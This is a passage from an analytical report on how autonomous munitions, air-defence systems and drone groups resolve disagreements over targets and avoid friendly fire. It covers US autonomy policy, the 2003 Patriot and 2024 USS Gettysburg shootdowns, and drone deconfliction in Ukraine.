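The commander's ratio of 99 to 1 is already supposed to include those later deaths, but someone who thinks it understates them can choose a lower one. If striking a friend is only nine times as bad as sparing an enemy, the threshold for attacking falls to 90 per cent, and the munitions should attack if all three reports are independent. If the scout and A share a model, the probability that the target is an enemy is still 50 per cent, and attacking makes sense only for a commander who thinks striking a friend is no worse than sparing an enemy. So the harm from inaction can justify overriding a dissenting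 drone, but only when there is good reason to think that the drones in the majority make independent errors. Decoys also weaken the case for independence, since a decoy that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others.

Planners also have to decide before launch what A should do if jamming blocks B's messages. If A attacks unless B vetoes, it can kill the crew of a friendly carrier because the veto was lost. Requiring B's agreement is safer for friendly forces because A holds its fire when a message is lost, but an enemy that can block messages between the two can then stop every attack.

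### Letting each munition act on its own

In the remaining option, each drone follows its own classification, so A attacks and B holds back. The drones exchange no messages, so jamming cannot disrupt this approach. Responsibility is also fairly clear, because each manufacturer answers for its own product.

It is still probably the worst rule for a group. A friendly vehicle is safe only if every munition identifies it correctly, so the classifier most prone to reporting an enemy effectively determines whether the group attacks. If each munition independently mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy 5 per cent of the time, at least one of two munitions would attack it in almost 10 per cent of encounters, and at least one of ten would in 40 per cent. The veto fails against real tanks at the same rates. The commander also wanted both munitions available to disable the target completely. If the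 vehicle is a tank, a strike by A alone may only damage it and alert its crew.

More time would help with any of these rules, but a second look by the same munition from the same angle would probably repeat any error. A view from a different side, or from a different kind of sensor, gives more new information. A human operator can add separate judgement, but one who sees only the drones' labels has no better evidence than the drones do. Crews of automated air defences have also attacked friendly aircraft that their systems had misidentified.

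### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves after a person has switched them on. The directive permits these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every attack. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

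One provision comes close to addressing the disagreement between A and B. It requires a weapon to be able to complete an attack within time, place and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. When the operator is out of reach, A can only end the attack, so B's dissent would work as a veto if it counted as a reason why A could not proceed.

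The directive has no rule for weapons that disagree, so it does not settle whether this disagreement counts. A's software would detect no problem, because the commander sent A to strike a tank and A has identified one with high confidence. Testing must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could cover such a disagreement if the testers fly both makers' weapons together. An approved weapon needs a new review after a substantial change to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures, but the directive does not list a change in the other machines the weapon flies with.

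The directive does not require a veto in general either. It lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. It requires the risk of unintended attacks to be at "acceptable levels", but states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by "never engaging targets". That fits a threshold such as 99 per cent better than an absolute bar, though the directive gives no number.

A and B may not even be autonomous weapons under these definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and it does not need the senior reviews. The commander did select this vehicle, but believed it was a tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives a similar example, in which a commander sends a swarm to attack a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm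 may then search for the individual tanks, since nobody has judged that any vehicle it finds belonged to the formation.

The directive's phrase about human judgement has no agreed definition. CNAS (2023) notes that the wording did not change from the 2012 version and had been central to the US position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify it. The US mission to the United Nations argued in 2016 that the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. That is reasonable, but it gives little help to a programmer who has to write a rule for drones A and B.

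In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that the policy covers how to develop autonomous weapons but gives limited guidance on how to use them. In his view, people exercise judgement when they design a weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to use it, and not only in the final moments before a strike. He proposes trained planners, a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and a formal system for reporting mishaps. On this view, a commander who chose a veto or a 99 per cent threshold before launch would be exercising human judgement over the dispute between A and B. But the commander would be judging a type of situation without having seen the vehicle. Jamming may allow no more than that, and the choice of rule matters more because nobody will be able to correct it later.

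### The order to revise the directive

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit a policy that AI systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

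The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. Under a literal reading, a munition is no longer controllable once jamming cuts it off from its operators. The revised directive could address this by stating what a weapon must do when it is out of contact and its target identification conflicts with another friendly weapon's.

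The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Some of the new policy may never become public, because the memorandum orders a classified annex. Meanwhile, plans for using the weapons have moved ahead. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want a new command for the military's scattered drone efforts to begin operating by 1 October 2027. That command could require every manufacturer to program the same rule for drones that disagree about a target, if the Pentagon decides on one.

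## Friendly fire by automated air defences

Crews operating air defence systems have faced real versions of the problem in the fictional example, where two munitions classify one vehicle differently. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and a third friendly aircraft attacked a Patriot radar. A Patriot battery combines a radar, computers and missile launchers, and can detect, classify and engage a target almost entirely by itself.

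Patriot's main job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. The batteries were not generally tasked with shooting at aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

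### A Tornado that looked like a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer of a Patriot battery below compared the aircraft's flight path with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The descending Tornado met them, so the battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

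The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The battery received no answer, and the crew, who had about one minute to decide, fired.

The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit warnings did not show. The coalition also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would probably not have responded in either mode.

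The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software was acting alone. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

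*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that Central Command blamed the jet's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery. The British list seems more useful because some transponders will always fail, so an air defence system that treats a missing signal as evidence of an enemy needs another way to identify friendly aircraft.

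The Tornado's crew had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but could not use it because they did not know their IFF had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure.

### The fighter that attacked a Patriot radar

Two days later, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which attacked a radar in response. The Defense Science Board recorded that the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system.

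This was the Tornado mistake in reverse. The rules allow a battery to fire at something that appears to be attacking its radar, and a pilot to fire at a radar that appears to be aiming at the aircraft. Each rule is reasonable self-defence, but if a battery and a friendly aircraft both follow them, one wrong identification can give each a reason to fire at the other.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries left their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no launcher would fire until somebody returned it to ready. This account is from Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance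 after the shootdowns.

On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who wanted only to prepare for an engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the missile, it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

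Standby and automatic mode each made sense separately, but in combination they gave an order to prepare the effect of an order to fire. Designers of autonomous platforms face the same risk whenever they add a safeguard to software that already has several modes, and testing the safeguard alone will not reveal the problem.

The official account differs from Hawley's on where the missile track came from. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Central Command found that a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that the coordination centre then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. In Hawley's account, interference produced the track and the jet happened to be in the wrong place. If he is right, better IFF equipment might not have helped, because there was no aircraft at the false track's position to answer a query. His explanation is more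 specific than Central Command's, which gave no reason for the misidentification, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

NBC News also reported that two batteries told the command centre they had detected an incoming missile. The second report must have looked like confirmation to the staff there. But if the same interference affected both radars, the second report added almost no evidence, just as a second drone adds almost none if it runs a copy of the first one's model.

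An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and a case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

Two of the Patriot system's 11 engagements during the campaign, or 18 per cent, shot down friendly aircraft. The other nine were against enemy missiles. The rate of friendly fire looks low only when measured against the roughly 41,000 sorties coalition aircraft flew, at one in 20,500.

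More generally, if a system engages all E enemy missiles and a fraction q of F friendly flights, the share of its engagements that hit friends is

qF / (qF + E).

With 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, an error on one flight in 1,000 would mean 41 attacks on friendly aircraft, or 82 per cent of all engagements. This calculation is rough because many of those flights never went near a Patriot. It also leaves out false alarms on which crews held their fire, and there is no count of these in the published reports. But it shows why the same software could be acceptable in one war and dangerous in another. If a thousand missiles had arrived, the two errors would have been a tiny share of the engagements.

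The Defense Science Board similarly concluded that largely automatic operation and crews trained to trust the software suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Hawley traces the mismatch to the 1970s, when Patriot's designers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard operated in a much emptier environment, and its users would have accepted far greater risks in a nuclear war.

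Identification friend or foe (IFF) might have reduced the errors, but the board found that its encrypted mode "performed very poorly". Training exercises had revealed the problem before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

### Crews taught to trust the computer

Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it gave operators few opportunities to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

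The Army had not given Patriot crews the knowledge they needed to override the system. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. The Army's inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley compares operators trained this way to the software they supervise, because both perform poorly in situations they were not prepared for.

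Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was confident in the automatic mode and then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 2004 the general in charge of air defence training asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. He argues that a system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

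### How one aircraft becomes two tracks

A better-trained crew would still have depended on what appeared on the screen. The Defense Science Board concluded that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and that the US military was a long way from having air defence systems that routinely exchange their data, work out which tracks belong to the same object and produce one shared picture. It noted that people commonly assumed the systems already did this.

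Connected systems can still have different pictures of the same airspace. In an example with invented figures, a ship and a Patriot battery are both tracking a friendly aircraft, which is 100 kilometres from the battery and flying at 250 metres per second. The ship receives an IFF reply and sends the battery its track, labelled as friendly. The battery detects the aircraft with its own radar but gets no IFF reply. Its computer must then determine whether the two tracks belong to the same aircraft. Suppose it treats them as one if they are less than 2 kilometres apart.

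Small errors can make this test fail. If the battery's radar points one degree away from the direction set in its computer, the measured position is off by about 1.7 kilometres at that range. If the ship's clock and the battery's differ by four seconds, the aircraft's position is off by another kilometre. If both errors are in the same direction, the tracks are about 2.7 kilometres apart, and the battery's screen shows one aircraft as two.

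| Track | Where it comes from | Identity shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ship, by data link | Friendly |
| 2 | The battery's own radar | Unknown |

An operator could reasonably read this as an unknown aircraft following a friendly one home. If the data link then fails, track 1 disappears and only the unknown aircraft remains.

Raising the limit from 2 to 3 kilometres would merge the two tracks correctly, but it would also merge a friendly aircraft with a real enemy flying 2.5 kilometres behind it. The enemy might then appear as friendly. No limit avoids both mistakes, so engineers have to reduce the underlying errors or compare more information, such as altitude and heading.

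CNA's *Navy Interoperability* describes a similar, hypothetical situation in which a destroyer, a radar aircraft and a fighter show the same jet with different positions, courses or identities, and one screen shows it as two aircraft. None of the crews knows that the others have a different picture. CNA calls this situation incredibly common. One reason is that the systems may all use the same message standard but process the messages differently.

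CNA's analysts find such discrepancies by recording what each crew's screen shows during an exercise and comparing the recordings with the aircraft's own GPS data. In the 1990s this research helped lead to a new method of matching tracks, which almost all US and allied weapons systems now use. About a decade later the Navy had to revise its rules for sharing tracks, partly because the method had been interpreted differently from system to system.

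### Rules on the data link, people on the radio

Tactical data links also have formal rules for disputes over tracks. On Link 16, the network that US and allied forces use to share tracks, each object should have one track number and one unit responsible for reporting it. Responsibility goes to the unit with the best data on the object's position, as measured by a quality score. Other units that detect the object report it only if their own data becomes clearly better.

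The rule works only after a unit has recognised that the object it is tracking is already on the network. In the example, the battery would not recognise that it and the ship were tracking the same aircraft, so it would report a second track, and every other unit on the link would receive both.

The quality score does not help with identity either, because a radar can measure an aircraft's position to within a few metres without providing any evidence of whose aircraft it is. When two units disagree about identity, they can flag the difference over the link, but someone with the authority generally has to decide which identity to use.

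Forces therefore appoint coordinators to maintain the shared picture, and they do much of this work by voice. A coordinator who suspected the two tracks were one aircraft could call the battery and the ship and compare altitudes and speeds. If that did not settle it, the coordinator could ask the pilot to turn left. If both tracks turned left together, they would almost certainly be the same aircraft.

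That conversation takes perhaps half a minute, but it would be hard to automate in full. Software could compare the altitudes and even send a drone a request to turn, but it would first have to detect that something was odd about two tracks that each looked normal. It would then need the authority to divert someone else's aircraft and a way to judge whether the turn was safe at that moment. Machines from different makers would also need a common way to make the request.

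People coordinate by voice partly because automatic coordination fails so often. The National Research Council's *Realizing the Potential of C4I* (1999) cites 43 significant interoperability problems that military testers found in 15 systems and weapons, such as Patriot and the Navy's Aegis combat system, during four exercises in 1996 and 1997. Most came from software faults specific to individual systems. Where systems could not exchange data, people read it out over the radio or retyped it, which the council considered inefficient and prone to error.

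In the Tornado case, even this was barely available. The battery could talk to its headquarters only through a neighbouring unit, and no question reached the pilot, who could have answered one. The Army briefing quoted by Government Executive called for better ways for air defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

### USS Gettysburg

More than twenty years later, an American warship with far better equipment made a similar mistake. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

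The cruiser's captain decided to fire because he believed the jets were anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking the ships. The Patriot launcher in 2003, by contrast, fired because of an automatic mode. The Navy's investigation, which TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes, judged the captain's decision wrong on the information available to him. But it found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain his understanding of it.

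The information reaching them was poor. The cruiser's IFF equipment had several intermittent faults, including old returns that stayed on the screen and replies that the system failed to match with tracks from the ships' shared radar network. The operators on duty did not know the equipment was unreliable. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening, and a fault affected the messages in which aircraft report their own positions. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar.

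Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes the human factors. Planners had not sent the air defence briefing to every unit involved. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned. Observers on the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, so two tracks labelled "unknown" matched what they expected an attack to look like. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the carrier's group, so the crews had had little chance to get used to working together.

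Voice communication might have stopped the second shot, and nearly did. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy also has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a suspected friendly fire incident. But calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The cruiser had fired its two missiles within about a minute of each other, and the officer running the watch for the carrier's group gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

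The Navy identified both technical and human causes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasised too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the readiness of crew members to challenge a colleague's mistake. Officials told TWZ that the IFF fault was present across the fleet, not only on cruisers, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis. That spending alone seems unlikely to have been enough. Working IFF would probably have prevented the shots, but an operator who knew that it was broken might also have prevented them.

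### What a person in the loop can add

People did catch some errors in these cases. The carrier group's staff got their first sign of trouble from their military lawyer, who noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Earlier that evening, the cruiser's captain had been surprised to learn that strike jets were switching to air defence, and had called his superiors to raise concerns. Patriot crews may also have prevented many other shootdowns in 2003. A held shot leaves no wreckage to investigate, so the published record is biased towards the occasions on which people failed.

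The Patriot crew's firing on the Tornado shows that a human decision is not a sufficient safeguard. Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exemptions for defences that must act faster. The Patriot crew had about a minute and still fired. More time would have helped them only if it had brought new information, such as a change in the aircraft's path or a call from someone who knew whose it was.

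The group also notes that Patriot and Aegis follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace an error afterwards. An air defence system that used machine learning to classify targets might make fewer mistakes, but its operators would have more trouble learning when to doubt it.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot. Twelve years later, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong and with teaching operators to question its classifications. But he thought training was still too short and crews still moved on before they became proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

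More human control can also stop the defence from firing in time. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask for permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so nobody found out whether permission would have arrived in time.

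## Drones sharing the sky over Ukraine

The skies over Ukraine are much busier than those Patriot crews watched in 2003. In September 2026, Ukrainian forces recorded the results of more than 1.8 million drone missions, according to defence ministry figures in RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026). Most of these drones have a human pilot, but their crews run into many of the disputes that autonomous platforms would, and Ukraine has begun to use software to help settle them.

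### The people behind one drone

Many strikes use a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using goggles that show its camera feed. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), one such strike takes three to six people. Each drone has its own pilot. An operator watches the feeds from sensors and electronic warfare equipment, which detects and jams radio signals. An engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack.

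CSIS does not say which crew member keeps the drone away from other drones, and probably no single person does. The pilot sees only what is in front of the camera. The operator watching the electronic warfare feed is best placed to notice jamming on a frequency, and the commander can delay the launch until the jamming stops. The engineer's work is mostly done by take-off.

Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, describes six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025 in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). The team's drones had no compass or satellite navigation, so the pilot relied on knowing the ground and on spoken directions from a navigator, who could usually also watch video from other drones. At the command post in Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024), a duty officer watched 16 to 18 pilots' feeds at once to help them.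 Someone watching several feeds can warn two pilots who are heading for the same place, much as a ship's officer would by radio.

### Crowded frequencies and friendly jamming

Over the front, radio channels are often scarcer than airspace. Jajcay reports that as many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies in the busiest areas. If two drones fly on the same frequency, their signals interfere and usually at least one crashes. The teams therefore took turns, sometimes waiting half an hour to take off, but this didn't always work. Interference from other drones, friendly or hostile, ruined at least 3 per cent of his team's missions.

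Ukrainian forces also jam their own drones. In *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic*, the Ukrainian drone operator Dimko Zhluktenko told Baker that Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drone uses some of the same frequencies as Russia's Zala, so a Ukrainian jammer aimed at the Zala also cuts off the Shark. Jajcay's team usually got notice before friendly jammers came on and kept its drones on the ground, sometimes for hours. About 3 per cent of its sorties failed because friendly jammers came on without notice. Another 31 per cent failed because of enemy jamming.

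By this count, far fewer drones were lost to poor coordination than to the enemy. But the count leaves out flights that never happened. Jajcay gives a success rate of 43 per cent for sorties flown, and 20 to 30 per cent once he includes requests that the team had to decline. The team must therefore have declined about 30 to 53 per cent of requests. Bad weather and technical faults account for some of those, but he does not say how many were due to interference. His figures also come from one team on one part of the front.

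Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. Nobody can jam the cable, and the crews do not have to compete with other teams for frequencies. But a crew can lose control of the drone if the cable snags, and the drone cannot easily circle or double back.

### Friendly drones taken for hostile ones

Zhluktenko told Baker that more than 60 drones might be in the air over a single mile of front. Infantry soldiers who cannot tell them apart sometimes jam every frequency they can. Another operator said some soldiers try to shoot down every drone they see. Jajcay describes infantry and vehicle crews who switched on small portable jammers when they heard a drone, without waiting to learn whose it was.

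This may be a sensible rule for the soldier, though Zhluktenko calls it panic. A soldier under an unidentified drone faces the reverse of the stakes that led the commander of the two munitions to demand near certainty. If being hit is 99 times worse than losing a friendly drone, jamming makes sense whenever the chance that the drone is hostile exceeds 1 per cent. But each time the soldier jams a friendly drone, the army loses a supply flight or a reconnaissance picture, and someone other than the soldier bears that loss.

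Russian forces evidently have the problem too. Ukranews' *Every second russian drone falls due to action of "friendly" EW systems* repeats the analyst Samuel Bendett's statement to Forbes that Russian jamming brought down about half of Russia's drones before they reached Ukrainian positions, because drone operators and jammer crews did not coordinate. That rate is many times Jajcay's. The article gives no method for the estimate, so it is better evidence that the problem is common than of the exact rate.

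### Two crews, one target

Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. This was largely deliberate, because commanders wanted a second strike and had the drones available, whereas auctions between vehicles are meant to prevent unintended duplication. A shared list of targets would therefore have to record what each crew intends to do as well as where it is going. Otherwise software could cancel a second strike that commanders wanted or allow an accidental one. Nobody appears to have published a count of accidental duplicates.

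Ukrainian units earn points for verified kills, and the best performers get priority for new equipment, according to Military Times' *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (2026). This might add to conflicts between units, since each has some reason to hit a target itself rather than leave it to a neighbouring unit, though the article describes no such case.

One way to prevent duplication is to have a single person assign the targets. *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes an app that lets one operator assign targets to several drone crews from a tablet, in real time and without radio calls. The app can prevent duplication only among the crews that use it.

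Machines can also follow an order fixed in advance. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes how Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours, which set the order in which they attack a ranked list of targets. If the first drone misses, the second sees this and takes over its target. A camera can read the order from the colours, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and those behind it may follow. Cloud or smoke could therefore disrupt this method, as lost messages disrupt an auction.

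### A shared map and a register of missions

Ukraine coordinates its drones mainly through Delta, a battlefield management system. CSIS traces it to a digital map that volunteers made in 2016 to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. Developers then added functions as units asked for them, including drone deconfliction, friend-or-foe identification, live video and messaging. Delta's users work from a common picture of the battlefield, as the coordinators on Link 16 do.

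The DELTA module that deals most directly with disputes between drones is Mission Control. Commanders can use it to allocate areas of responsibility, plan crews' routes and coordinate drone flights with neighbouring units, electronic warfare and air defence, according to Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews' Missions*. This is deconfliction by keeping forces apart in space, which armies practised long before they had computers. The software lets people draw up and share the plan faster, and it lets jammer crews learn about friendly flights before switching on.

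In *The Mission Control module is now accessible to all DELTA users*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported 900 missions a day from more than 300 units by March 2025. It claimed that the module minimises the risk of friendly fire, but gave no figures for incidents before and after the module's introduction.

In January 2026 the defence minister ordered every drone crew to log its missions. Crews must give details including the type of drone, launch site, route and task, according to Military Times. The number of results entered rose from about 196,000 a month at the start of the year to more than 1.8 million in September, or about 60,000 a day. Much of the increase probably reflects crews complying with the order rather than flying more. The figures count reports and do not show how many disputes the module settled or prevented.

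A register helps only if crews fill it in and the people who need the information check it. A commander planning tomorrow's flights has time to check, but a soldier who hears a drone overhead probably doesn't, which may be why shared maps have not ended panic jamming.

Other armies want the system anyway. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* that Germany will adapt it for its own forces, but without access to Ukraine's combat data.

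### Groups that plan their own routes

Some newer software makes plans as well as sharing them. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and the software calculates routes that keep a group of drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

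The ministry reports that the Da Vinci Wolves assault battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of using the software. One month's results from one battalion are weak evidence that the software caused the increase, particularly when they come from a ministry that is promoting it. The description covers only collisions within the group and does not mention what happens when another unit's drone crosses one of the routes.

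Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, divides the work similarly. According to The Straits Times, its drones find their own way to an area and circle there, exchanging messages by radio, until the operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified.

### Swarmer's drones

Software from Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, lets the drones decide some things among themselves. The best account is a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, which To Vima reprinted as *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. The report drew on information from both the company and a senior Ukrainian officer.

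In a common mission, one reconnaissance drone flies with two others that carry small bombs. An operator gives them an area to search and the command to engage when they find an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the other two, and those two determine between them which one releases its bombs and when. The company's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said that the group can adapt, for instance if one drone's battery runs out.

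| Drones in the group | Status in September 2025 | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The officer's usual number | Ukrainian officer |
| Up to 8 | Used by others in combat | Ukrainian officer |
| Up to 25 | Tested | Swarmer |
| More than 100 | Test in preparation | Swarmer |

The officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, and that each mission took three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of nine. He also said that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded the network.

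The risk of overload rises as groups grow. If every drone sends a separate message to every other, *n* drones send *n*(*n* − 1) messages per round. That is 6 for three drones, 56 for eight and 9,900 for a hundred. Broadcasting each message to the whole group would cut the hundred drones' total to 100, though they would still have to share the radio channel. The officer did not explain how the company fixed the problem.

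The Journal does not make clear whether the operator sees the position before the drones attack it or authorises the attack in advance. Swarmer said that a human makes the final decision. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), Alex Fink, one of the company's leaders, said that either human pilots carry out the attack or operators select the targets for the drones. He did not think anyone could yet trust the technology to judge whether a target was relevant. On that account, a person decides whether the target is an enemy, while the drones settle disputes over order and timing.

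Swarmer (2026) claimed in a press release, shortly after listing its shares on Nasdaq, that its software had supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The company has not said how many of these involved several drones coordinating with each other, and a mission in which the software helped one pilot fly one drone would apparently count too.

### Who coordinated Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at four Russian air bases with 117 FPV drones launched from trucks parked nearby. In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, Yamada and Schaefer (2025) present the operation, known as Spiderweb, as a demonstration of autonomy. They write that people assigned the tasks and launched the drones but claim, without citing evidence, that "autonomy enabled distributed navigation, deconfliction, and timing". The two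 work for Booz Allen and Shield AI, which sell autonomous systems, and they declare a commercial interest.

Ukrainian officials describe an attack coordinated mostly by advance planning. According to SSU's *June 1, 2025*, the security service's own account, the drones attacked all four bases simultaneously "at a predetermined moment", so people had set the timing. In UNN's *Head of the SBU revealed some details*, Vasyl Maliuk, who ran the operation, said that each drone operator received a specific target aircraft, a terrain model and a route. If no two drones had the same target and their routes did not cross, they had no conflicts to settle in flight. The bases were also far apart, so the four groups could not interfere with each other.

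The drones also had pilots. Ukrainian and US officials quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Mysterious Ukrainian Couple Behind SBU's Operation Spiderweb* said the drones were guided through live camera feeds and local mobile phone networks.

Yamada and Schaefer's claims about navigation are better supported. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that an open-source autopilot, ArduPilot, kept drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, thought pilots probably took manual control near the targets. It also quotes the SBU as saying that some drones lost signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route.

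This fallback behaviour was well chosen because a drone that lost its pilot kept to a route that planners had already separated from the others, so it did not need to negotiate with them. Autonomy supported deconfliction in the limited sense that the autopilot preserved a separation people had designed. These accounts contain no mention of the drones exchanging messages or changing each other's plans. They may have done so, since much about the operation remains secret, but the public evidence suggests that the 117 drones were carrying out a human plan.

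### How much is automatic in late 2026

Officials in Kyiv are more cautious than the companies. In May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, director of the defence ministry's AI centre, told the news agency AFP that drone swarms were "in the test phase", according to blue News. Andriy Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said the projects were not yet large-scale but that massive use was possible in the coming years.

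The mission counts support them. Even if all 100,000 missions Swarmer claims involved coordinated groups, they would average about 4,200 a month over two years, whereas crews entered 1.8 million results in September 2026 alone. The company's share would be around a quarter of one per cent, although the periods differ and the two totals may not count missions in the same way. Other firms' groups would add to that, and use may have grown since April, but coordinated missions would probably still be a small share of the total.

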